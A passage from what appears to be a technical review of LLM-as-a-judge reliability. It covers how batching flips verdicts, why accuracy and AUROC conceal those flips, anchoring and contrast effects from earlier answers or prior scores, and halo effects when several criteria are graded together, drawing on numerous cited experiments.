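The formula comes from geometry. If *ρ* = 1 − *D*, the first score can be written as *U* and the second as *ρU* + √(1 − *ρ*²)*V*, where *U* and *V* are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The point (*U*, *V*) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The first score is positive on one half of the plane, and the second is positive on that half rotated by the angle *θ* = arccos *ρ*. The scores have opposite signs in two wedges of angle *θ*, which cover 2*θ*/2π = *θ*/π of all directions.

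| Share of variance from context, *D* | Decisions that flip at the median |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 23.0% |

For small *D*, the flip rate is close to √(2*D*)/π, so it grows with the square root of the context's share of the variance. Reducing that share from 10% to 1% removes only about two thirds of the flips, because many items are close to the cut-off, where even a small shift in score can flip the grade.

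Fewer items score close to the cut-off when it is far from the median, so fewer grades flip. The flip rate is roughly *e*<sup>−*h*²/2</sup> times the rate for a cut-off at the median, where *h* is the distance between the cut-off and the median in standard deviations. If only 16% of items pass, *h* is about 1 and there are about 61% as many flips as with a cut-off at the median.

The model, fitted to the five smaller judges, gives a *D* between 0.06 and 0.24 on harm and short answers, and between 0.005 and 0.008 on stars. It also predicts patterns it was not fitted to. Its prediction for the share of items whose decision varied across six batches was off by 0.4 points on average. With fifteen batches, it underestimates this share by 1.8 points, probably in part because it assumes the context matters equally for every item.

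The square root also affects the split between order, slot and membership. The first bit of added variance causes more flips than the same amount added later, so splitting the flips gives a larger share to order, which the subtraction counts first. Order accounts for 42–69% of *D*, slot for 9–32% and membership for 1–25%. A follow-up that graded every batch in nine different orders narrowed the range for membership to 11–22%.

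### Why accuracy hides the changes

Suppose a judge grades 100 short answers in one set of batches and gets 25 decisions wrong. When it grades the same answers in a different set of batches, it again gets 25 wrong, but only 18 of the mistakes are the same. It has corrected seven of its earlier mistakes and made seven new ones, so 14 students have a different result even though accuracy is 75% both times.

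In general, if *e<sub>A</sub>* and *e<sub>B</sub>* are the error rates in two conditions and *e<sub>AB</sub>* is the share of items that are wrong in both, then for yes-or-no decisions

flip rate = *e<sub>A</sub>* + *e<sub>B</sub>* − 2*e<sub>AB</sub>*.

We can calculate *e<sub>A</sub>* and *e<sub>B</sub>* from accuracy, but not *e<sub>AB</sub>*. The error rates on harm and short answers were between 20% and 38%. If two sets of verdicts each have a 20% error rate, they can differ on anywhere from 0% to 40% of the items.

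Xie and Alanwar measured agreement with human labels by AUROC. On the harm task, this is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Under the threshold model, the loss of AUROC is proportional to *D*, while the flip rate is proportional to the square root of *D*. If a judge has an AUROC of 0.80 and the context supplies 10% of the variance in scores among comments with the same human label, the AUROC falls only to 0.79. But if the cut-off is at the median score of the comments with one label, 14.4% of the decisions on those comments flip.

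Moving from individual grading to batches changed the AUROC of the five smaller judges by between −0.033 and +0.010 on the two harder tasks. Most of these changes were larger than chance would explain, but a developer could easily accept them. For the four larger judges, the AUROC on harm rose by 0.011 to 0.057, so test results on labelled comments would have favoured batching, although 8.4–14.6% of these judges' harm decisions changed between two partitions.

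AUROC can also miss a change in strictness, because it measures only how well the scores separate the two groups. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it graded them individually and 31% in batches, while its AUROC rose from 0.827 to 0.835. GLM-4-9B flagged 48% both ways, but its batch and individual verdicts differed on 16.1% of comments.

Pipal and colleagues advise social scientists that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models. They tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets, and in batches of up to 100, six stayed within 2 percentage points of their accuracy when given one tweet at a time. But they measured only accuracy and tested only one shuffled order of the tweets. A 2-point drop in accuracy shows that at least 2% of the decisions changed, and the actual share could be far higher.

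Pipal and colleagues also argue that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which was 6–21%. But coder disagreement includes every tweet on which two people differ, so it should be compared with the flip rate, not the net loss of accuracy. Their result supports batching for a study that reports the overall accuracy of its labels, but it does not show that a given tweet would keep its label.

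Measures of ranking quality also miss this instability. Frohmann and colleagues had models score 100 passages for a search query, 20 to a prompt, and kept every passage above a cut-off. Reshuffling the passages changed their slots, order and neighbours. Five trained versions of Qwen3-4B scored within 0.010 of each other on nDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a ranking fills its top ten places. But the overlap between the sets kept after two different shuffles (the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either) ranged from 0.66 for the least stable version to 0.84 for the most stable.

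GPT-5.4 ranked the passages better than any of these versions, but its overlap was 0.71, about the same as two lists of twelve passages with only ten in common. So a strong commercial model can also make unstable decisions in a batch, at least when the items are passages for one query.

### A better score with more mistakes

In the cases above, accuracy barely changed because errors and corrections roughly balanced. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, found a case where the score improved even though most of the changed decisions got worse.

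A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, starting with a screening of titles and abstracts. Hida and colleagues had two models do this screening for five software engineering reviews with 6,642 papers in total. The models screened each paper individually and then in batches of 20 from the same review. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6–26.7% of decisions for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3–14.0% for GPT-5-mini.

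For Llama, these changes are much larger than the effect of a small edit to the prompt. Telling the model what share of papers belonged in the review changed at most 2.3% of its individual decisions and none of its batched ones. The same edit changed up to 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's individual decisions and 9.3% of its batched ones, so batching explains only part of that model's changes. Hida and colleagues tried only one arrangement of each batch, so they could not separate the effect of the papers' order from the effect of which papers were in the batch.

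The improved score came from a review of research on code comments, in which 71 of 2,048 papers were relevant. The researchers used the F2 score, which treats a missed paper as a worse error than an unnecessary one:

F2 = 5*TP* / (5*TP* + 4*FN* + *FP*),

where *TP* is the number of relevant papers included, *FN* the number of relevant papers missed, and *FP* the number of irrelevant papers included.

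Batching raised Llama's F2 from 0.37 to 0.46. It moved 101 papers from "exclude" to "include", of which 29 were relevant and 72 were not. It also moved 13 papers from "include" to "exclude", all of them relevant. Batching therefore corrected 29 decisions and made 85 others wrong. F2 still rose because the model found a net 16 more relevant papers, and F2 gives a missed paper four times the weight of a wrongly included one.

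This may be a good trade for a team that will read every included paper anyway. But the higher score doesn't show that the model missed 13 relevant papers it had previously found. In the other four reviews, Llama's F2 changed by −0.101 to +0.043, so the gain was not consistent across reviews.

### Whether the individual verdict is the right one

When a verdict flips, at least one of the two verdicts depended on something besides the item, but the flip doesn't show which verdict was wrong. Individual grading rightly marked the student's answer about tolerance as correct, but that is only one example.

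Xie and Alanwar compared verdicts on items graded individually with the majority verdict from fifteen random batches. The two differed on 8.4–17.8% of items in the harm and short-answer tasks, so the disagreement is not just noise that averaging would remove. Where they differed, the majority verdict matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of judge and task. Grading items individually removes the influence of neighbouring items, but the judge can still be wrong. New prompt instructions also changed 3.1–8.3% of the five smaller judges' individual verdicts.

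The exact percentages may also differ in other settings. Xie and Alanwar's main judges were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Xie and Alanwar used one prompt template and one rewording of it, in English, and their batches held unrelated items. A judge grading rival answers to the same question has more to compare, which could strengthen or weaken the effect of neighbouring answers.

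Some evidence comes from a commercial model, though in a different arrangement. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 student reports, either separately or one after another in a single conversation. At each step, the conversation contained the earlier reports and the model's grades for them, but not the later reports.

The researchers compared the grades using a correlation that reaches 1 when two sets of grades keep the students in the same relative standing. The correlation was 0.37 between grading reports separately and grading them in one conversation in alphabetical order, and 0.53 between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. In another test, on 180 reports, repeated runs of separate grading had a correlation of at least 0.67. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a student's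 standing depended on which reports Grok had graded before.

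## Do early answers pull later grades up or down?

A strong early answer can raise the grades that follow it (anchoring) or lower them (contrast), and published experiments have found both effects under different conditions. When a judge scores several passages for one search query in a batch, good early passages usually lower the scores of later ones. When a prompt shows an earlier score for the answer being graded, the new grade tends to move towards that score. Flip rates don't distinguish between these effects because they only measure how many verdicts change with the batch.

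### What each effect predicts

Let *g* be the grade an answer would get alone, and *e* the grade of whatever came before it. A simple formula covers both effects:

new grade = *g* + *k*(*e* − *g*).

If *k* is positive, the grade moves towards the earlier one (anchoring). If *k* is negative, it moves away (contrast).

Answer C about the Moon is worth 3 on its own. The table shows its grade when it comes after the excellent answer A (5) or the wrong answer B (1). We assume that the judge moves C's grade by a quarter of the gap between C's grade and the earlier answer's. The last row instead shows a judge that becomes half a point harsher after any earlier answer, good or bad.

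| Judge | C after A | C after B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Anchoring, *k* = 0.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 | +1 |
| Contrast, *k* = −0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| General harshness | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

An experiment therefore needs to test the same answer both after a good one and after a bad one. If C always follows A, a 2.5 could come from either contrast or general harshness, and if C always follows B, anchoring can't be distinguished from general harshness.

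### Passages score lower after good ones

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested the effect of both better and worse earlier answers, using passages for a search query. They took ten queries from a public test collection in which human assessors had scored every passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (contains the exact answer), and ran 20 trials per query. In each trial, they drew four or eight passages scored 2 and put them after passages scored 3 in one batch, and after the same number of passages scored 0 in another. The judge scored each batch in a single reply.

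The table gives the average score of the relevance-2 passages, first after good passages and then after irrelevant ones.

| Judge | 4 early, 4 later | 4 early, 8 later | 8 early, 8 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37, 1.86 | 1.42, 1.80 | 1.30, 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08, 1.67 | 1.24, 1.74 | 1.29, 2.06 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.68, 2.07 | 1.91, 2.08 | 1.97, 2.10 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.65, 2.04 | 1.81, 1.83 | 1.75, 1.70 |

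In every arrangement, the first three judges scored the same passages lower after good passages than after bad ones. For GPT-4o the difference was 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The early passages differed by three points, so *k* is about −0.17 to −0.26. Chen and colleagues call this threshold priming, because the early passages seem to set the standard by which later ones are judged.

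Llama-2-70B followed the pattern only in the shortest batches. With four early passages and eight later ones, it showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.434). With eight of each, the difference reversed but was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). In that setup, the later passages scored significantly higher after good ones on five queries and significantly lower on two. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which reports the effect "regardless of the combination and model used".

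The effect also varied by query. For the query about the life cycle of the flea, GPT-3.5 gave the later passages an average score of 1.84 after eight irrelevant passages and 0.61 after eight good ones. For the query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o scored the later passages slightly higher after good passages than after irrelevant ones in two of the three arrangements.

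The judge never graded the relevance-2 passages alone, so the experiment cannot show whether good earlier passages lowered their scores or irrelevant ones raised them. The experiment also changed the earlier texts and their scores together, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. High early scores may have raised the later ones while the texts themselves lowered them by more.

Human assessors can show the same tendency. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) found in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* that people who started with documents of low relevance rated later documents higher than did people who started with more relevant ones. In another study of relevance assessment, which Chen and colleagues cite, a high score for the first document instead tended to raise the score of the second. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*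 (2022) lists reports of both contrast and its opposite, assimilation, in sports competitions and in the *Idol* television series.

Earlier answers may also have no short-term effect on later grades. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined the votes of people who compare pairs of model answers on the website Arena. Seeing an answer from a strong model did not make voters harsher in the next comparison. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between voters, the next verdict was slightly milder.

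### An attempted remedy for threshold priming

The four judges in the 2024 experiment are long out of date. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) used the same design on 49 other queries, with GPT-3.5 and two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, which are also old by now. They tested later passages with a human score of 1 or 2, each with four combinations of batch lengths, for eight settings in all.

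The researchers tried to reduce this bias by having the judge imitate a personality, because psychologists have linked some personality traits to weaker cognitive biases. They had a language model write ten prompts, one for a high and one for a low level of each "Big Five" trait. They counted the settings in which each personality reduced the gap between scores given after good passages and those given after irrelevant ones. High openness reduced the gap in all eight settings for Llama-3-70B and in seven for Llama-3-8B, but in only two for GPT-3.5. High agreeableness reduced it in all eight settings for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism was the most consistent across models, reducing the gap in six of the eight settings for each.

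These counts are weak evidence for a remedy. They do not show how much the gap shrank, and with ten personalities tested, some would do well by chance. The researchers did not check accuracy either, and a judge that gave every passage the same score would have no gap. The follow-up also does not confirm the direction of the effect in newer models, because it reports only the absolute size of the gap, which could come from either anchoring or contrast.

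### An earlier score for the same answer

A judge can also see an old score for the answer it is grading. This happens when a system sends a rejected draft back for revision and keeps the first judge's score in the record. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score affects the next grade.

They had GPT-5.2 write one answer of moderate to good quality for each of 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges graded each answer alone, on a scale from 0 to 5 on which 4 or more meant acceptance. The prompt came in three versions:

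- the task, the answer and the grading criteria only
- the same, with a line stating that the answer was a revision
- the same as the second, with an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from 0 up to 3.99.

The answer's text never changed, and the prior score was unrelated to its quality. Each judge graded each version 100 times at each of four temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable grade. The table compares the third version with the first.

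| Judge | Change in average grade | Change in share accepted, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The 95% interval for the change in grade is entirely below zero for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. The largest fall was 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.71 in the paper's abstract is Cohen's *d* for Llama-3.2-3B, which is the difference in average grades divided by the spread of the grades. That judge's grades fell by a quarter of a point, which was large relative to their small spread.

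The effect was much weaker in code review, at −0.05 on average, than in the other three kinds of task, where it was between −0.28 and −0.34. Grades also fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of judge and task with an average between 3.0 and 4.5, so the result is not explained by grades close to 5 having more room to fall than to rise.

All the prior scores were below 4, so the experiment tested only for a downward pull. The grades fell towards the prior score, as expected from anchoring, but they would also have fallen if the judges were harsher on an answer that looked like a failed attempt. The prompt with the score also included an attempt number, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

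### Does the value of the score matter?

If a judge anchors on a prior score, rather than just grading more harshly when it sees one, a prior score of 1 should lower the grade more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on a creative writing task that had shown a strong effect. The judge's average grade was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt called the answer a revision, and 4.36 when it also gave a prior score.

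They also recorded the probability the model gave each digit as it began to write the grade. Without a prior score, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With a prior score, the probability of "4" was almost exactly 1, whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The researchers describe this as a threshold, because the presence of the score changes the grade but its value hardly matters. In the same test on three Llama models, the smallest showed a weak version of the pattern and the other two showed almost no change.

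But the first digit is the same for a 4.2 and a 4.8. GPT-4.1 gave fractional scores, as its average of 4.36 shows, and the fractions could have varied with the prior score.

On a summarisation task, the value of the prior score did matter. GPT-4.1's grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score (*k* = 0.27). The average grade was 4.25 without a prior score, and the prior scores averaged 2.48, so the anchoring formula predicts an average of 4.25 + 0.27 × (2.48 − 4.25) = 3.77, close to the actual 3.82. The summarisation task thus fits ordinary anchoring well, while the other task looks more like a reaction to any sign of an earlier failure. Both involve a single answer and a single judge.

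Clearer evidence of anchoring comes from tasks where the judge chooses a label rather than a score. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 cases from a system that checks advertising messages against a company's rules, with three possible labels and a correct label from a human. GPT-4.1 judged 219 of these cases with and without a randomly chosen wrong label, presented as the result of an earlier evaluation. When the prompt included the wrong label, the number of correct answers fell from 167 to 150, and the number of answers matching the wrong label rose from 25 to 41. The rise was almost as large as the fall. A judge that had merely become stricter or more careless would not have favoured a randomly chosen label in this way.

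An older model had labelled the other 222 cases wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. A second judge is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes, but showing it the first verdict nearly halved the share it corrected.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One told the judge to analyse the answer criterion by criterion before grading it. The other warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. They tested both with GPT-4.1 on the summarisation task:

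| Prompt | Grade without prior score | Grade with prior score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning did not reduce the total effect, and step-by-step analysis increased it by nearly half. With the warning, the grade no longer rose and fell with the prior score, but it was still about half a point lower whenever a score was present. A developer who compared only high and low prior scores would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

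The warning did better on the 219 advertising cases, where accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label in 4.3% of the cases it had got right without the label, compared with 10.2% under the original prompt and 13.4% with step-by-step analysis. Even with the warning, though, it corrected fewer of the older model's errors when the wrong label was shown (22.5%, compared with 29.7% without the label).

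### Why this differs from a batch

The prior score in these experiments was for the same answer the judge was grading, not a rival. An earlier reviewer's score is normally evidence about an answer, and nothing in the prompt revealed that this one was random, so a careful human might also give it some weight. Answer A's grade is not that kind of evidence about answer C, so a judge that moves towards an earlier score for the same answer won't necessarily move towards a rival's grade.

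A scored example of a different answer is closer to what a batch contains. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade four candidates separately, after adding to the prompt an answer to another question and the score the model had given it earlier. The best candidate got the highest grade on 71.7% of questions without an example, 72.4% with a good example and 73.8% with a bad one. When they averaged eight grades per candidate, the bad example made almost no difference (81.7% against 81.5%).

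These results don't show whether grades were pulled up or down. All four candidates had the same example in their prompts, so an equal rise or fall in their grades would leave the ranking unchanged. In a batch, each candidate has different grades before it, and an uneven shift can change the ranking.

### Earlier verdicts in a running conversation

Some systems send items one after another in a single conversation, so each new verdict follows all the earlier ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models this way on three yes-or-no questions: whether a piece of code is ready for use, whether a comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 exchanges about other items. Temkit wrote these exchanges in advance and gave every earlier item a correct verdict. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no" in some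 conversations, 90% "yes" in others, and evenly split in the rest.

Conversation history changed the most common verdict in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and conversation. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Verdicts shifted most on items that a model already judged inconsistently in fresh conversations.

The paper describes the verdicts as following the history, with an extra drift towards "no". Its data point the other way. It measures each shift as the share of a target answer after the history, minus its share in a fresh conversation. The target is "no" for the mostly-"no" and the balanced histories, and "yes" for the mostly-"yes" history. The averages were −0.113, −0.101 and +0.053, so in terms of "yes" answers the results are:

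| Earlier verdicts | Change in share of "yes", percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11.3 |
| Half "no", half "yes" | +10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 |

The paper's other measurements are consistent with this reading. In fresh conversations about code, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 0.13, which rose after both mostly-"no" and mostly-"yes" histories. The same model rejected the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" ten times out of ten in fresh conversations, but approved it all ten times after a run of mostly "no" verdicts.

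Most of the change is therefore a general shift towards leniency, which appeared after every kind of history. Judges were also six points more lenient after rejections than after approvals. One possible reason is that the rejected items were plainly bad, such as code with serious security holes, and made borderline items look acceptable by comparison. Judgements of clearly bad test items barely changed.

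For two small models on the code question, Temkit also replaced the earlier judgments with trivia, such as the capital of France. The shift shrank from 30 to 5 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama-3.2-3B, so a long conversation alone explains only part of the leniency.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment with student reports also found a general shift in grades. Grok-4.1-Fast gave the reports significantly different grades in a running conversation than when it graded them separately (*p* < 0.001), but the paper does not give the direction. Reversing the order of the students did not significantly change the overall level of the grades (*p* = 0.151), although it changed how the students compared with one another. Either anchoring or contrast could produce this pattern, because a reversal gives some students stronger predecessors and others weaker ones.

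Zhou and colleagues conclude that history moves the grades away from those of human experts, but their evidence for this is thin. They checked what share of the reports with low human grades also fell in the model's bottom fifth. It was 42% with separate grading, and 33% and 25% in the two conversations, which matches five, four and three reports out of twelve.

### Does the first answer anchor the rest?

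The general claim that early answers in a batch pull later grades up or down lacks support. None of these experiments changed only the first answer and then followed the grades of the others. The closest, by Chen and colleagues in 2024, changed the first four or eight passages, and the later scores mostly moved away from the early ones. Xie and Alanwar showed that replacing earlier verdicts in a batch of unrelated items changes later decisions, but they counted the changes without reporting their direction.

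There is also little sign that the earliest answers have more influence than later ones. Temkit put five mostly-"no" exchanges at the start of a 50-exchange conversation, at the end, or spread throughout it, and the shift was nearly the same in all three cases. That test covered two small models and one kind of question.

The evidence for anchoring comes from prompts that include a score or label for the item being judged. Contrast appears when the prompt first shows other items of clearly higher or lower quality, which can serve as a standard of comparison. This suggests that putting the excellent answer A first is more likely to lower the middling answer C's grade by a point than to raise it. But the evidence comes mainly from old models scoring search passages, and with Llama-2-70B even the direction of the effect changed with the length of the batch.

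When one prompt asks for several grades of a single answer, such as its accuracy and its clarity, the setup is closer to the one in which judges moved their grades towards a number they had seen, because the earlier grades concern the same answer.

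## Is there a halo effect in LLM grading?

When an LLM judge grades several qualities of one answer in a single reply, the grades can affect each other. Asking for each grade in a separate prompt reduces this halo effect. It is still unclear whether LLM judges show more of it than trained human graders. There seems to be no published experiment showing that a strong answer's halo raises the next answer's grade.

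### What counts as a halo

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. An old textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives its usual symptom as high correlations between ratings of unrelated abilities. More exactly, a rater shows a halo if the ratings of two traits correlate more strongly than the traits themselves do.

Researchers rarely know how strongly the traits themselves correlate. Suppose two judges grade the four Moon answers for clarity and accuracy, and differ only on D's accuracy. The fair judge gives D a 3 because of the two-week cycle, and the other gives it a 5 because it is well written.

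| Answer | Clarity, both judges | Accuracy, fair judge | Accuracy, judge with a halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Correlation with clarity | | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The halo raises the correlation from 0.52 to 0.78. But without D in the set, the fair judge's correlation would be 0.76. A high correlation can therefore come from a biased judge or from a set of answers in which the clear ones also happen to be accurate.

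When a rater's scores for different traits correlate, psychologists call the part of the correlation that comes from the traits themselves "true halo" and the part that the rater adds "illusory halo". In a review of research on human raters, Murphy and colleagues concluded that studies had not managed to separate the two. They proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research.

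### Correlations between criteria

Most early studies of LLM judges compared the correlations between a model's grades on different criteria with the same correlations in human grades. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries of news articles for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Each prompt contained one summary, and GPT-4 gave all four scores in one reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

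A gap that large suggests a halo, but the experts' figure is a poor estimate of how strongly the traits are related. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and grades that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with anything.

In a second experiment, Stureborg and colleagues varied the position of coherence among the four scores. When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored coherence first, its agreement with the experts (Kendall's τ) was 0.400. Agreement was 0.391 when coherence came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came fourth. The earlier scores may therefore have made the later ones slightly worse, but the experiment does not show that coherence scores moved towards the earlier scores. Both models date from 2023.

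Two other papers from 2024 found similar patterns. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* reports that LLM scores for different aspects of a text correlate significantly more than human scores do. *Style Outweighs Substance* applies factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many correlated ones, to GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot answers. The ratings for correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on a single factor, with weights of 0.81 to 0.84. Those for safety and conciseness barely depended on it (0.10 and −0.10), so GPT-4o was not just giving every aspect the same grade. Correct answers may also tend to be complete and well presented, which would produce the same pattern without a halo effect.

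Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI grade your essays?*, found that scores on different criteria were less strongly correlated for o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, than for the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Five models graded 20 German school essays, one essay per prompt, on nine criteria and overall quality. The correlations between criteria were nearly always at least 0.8 for GPT-3.5 and at least 0.75 for GPT-4o, higher than for the 37 teachers who graded the same essays. The correlations for o1 were closer to the teachers'.

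Two open models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, also had low correlations between criteria, but for a different reason. When they graded the same essay ten times, the grades agreed no better than chance. Random error weakens correlations. If the errors in two grades are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>2</sub>),

where *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the reliabilities of the two grades, meaning the share of their variance that is not error. With reliabilities of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. With reliabilities near zero, even a strong halo would be invisible.

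Noise does not explain the result for o1, whose reliability was 0.80, between GPT-4o's 0.73 and GPT-3.5's 0.84. The finding is still uncertain because the sample had only 20 essays. At that size, a measured correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.90.

### An audit against trained human raters

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli tried to control for the essays' real quality when measuring the halo effect. He fixed his hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Twelve LLM judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. For each essay, a judge graded five competencies in one short reply, with no room for reasoning.

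The analysis starts with a statistical model that predicts every grade. If *P<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of grade *k* and *P*<sub>*k*−1</sub> that of the grade below it, then

log(*P<sub>k</sub>* / *P*<sub>*k*−1</sub>) = *θ* − *α* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ<sub>k</sub>*,

where *θ* is the quality of the essay, *α* the severity of the judge, *δ* the difficulty of the competency, *ρ* an adjustment for the repeated run and *τ<sub>k</sub>* the difficulty of reaching grade *k*. Subtracting the predicted grade from the actual one leaves a residual. The halo measure is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies.

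Suppose the model predicts 120 points out of 200 for each of an essay's five competencies, and a judge gives 160 for each. All five residuals are positive. If a judge's residuals regularly rise and fall together like this, its grades share something that the essay's estimated quality does not explain.

The judges averaged 0.26 on this measure, ranging from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The raw correlations between competencies were much higher, at 0.48 to 0.79, because they also reflect real differences in quality between essays.

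The Brazilian data did not identify individual human raters, so Sunkavalli took his human baseline from ASAP, a collection of English school essays with two trained raters per essay. The raters' halo values were between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another, and the pooled baseline was 0.148. The LLM judges' average exceeded this baseline by 0.116, just over the required margin of 0.10, so on this first comparison they had more halo than trained raters.

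But the judges had graded Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the people had graded English essays on other traits. In a follow-up, eleven of the judges graded the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters, and a single statistical model for each set covered both. The result reversed:

| Essays | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
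| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had a higher value than the more halo-prone human rater on either set.

The values for the human raters changed too, from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only people to 0.36 to 0.59 when it included the LLM judges, although the human grades were the same. One likely reason is that the model estimates an essay's quality from all the grades the essay receives. With only two human raters, much of their general impression of an essay counts as its quality. With eleven LLM judges added, the estimate depends mostly on the judges' grades, and a person who likes an essay more than the judges do has positive residuals on every trait. The measure may then count general disagreement with the majority as a halo effect, which would make the human raters look worse.

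Sunkavalli therefore considers it unresolved whether LLM judges have less halo than people until someone repeats the matched comparison with a preregistered plan. He notes that he ran the follow-up only after seeing the first result, when a reviewer pointed out the mismatch, and might not have run it if the first comparison had found no excess.

### Grading criteria together or separately

A more direct test grades the same answer under two conditions, with all the criteria in one prompt or with each criterion in a separate prompt. The answer's actual qualities are the same in both conditions, so they cannot explain a difference in the grades.

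In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) had human crowd workers rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. The workers rated one criterion in some tasks and all five in others. When they rated all five together, a worker's ratings of one text varied less across the criteria, with the variance falling from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles. The average ratings barely changed.

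These falls of 37% and 28% probably overstate the halo effect. Workers avoided extreme ratings when they rated everything together, so the variance between their ratings of different texts fell too, by 21% and 11%. The single-criterion tasks also ran on different days, and a worker's standards may vary from day to day.

Sunkavalli ran a similar test in which six of the cheaper LLM judges regraded 125 of the Brazilian essays, with a separate call for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was not part of the registered plan, but it is the clearest evidence that grades in a single reply influence one another. It also suggests that separate prompts only partly fix the problem. A judge still reads the whole essay each time, so good prose can affect its grade for the argument even when it is grading only the argument.

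Grading several criteria together also changes an LLM judge's verdicts, though not necessarily because of a halo effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the verdicts judges give on up to ten criteria for one answer when they grade each criterion separately and when they grade them all in one reply. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed on three benchmarks: HealthBench (medical conversations), ResearchQA (scientific questions) and FLASK (general instructions).

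| Judge | HealthBench, yes or no | ResearchQA, 0 to 4 | FLASK, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1% | 22.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.6% | 23.2% | 27.8% |
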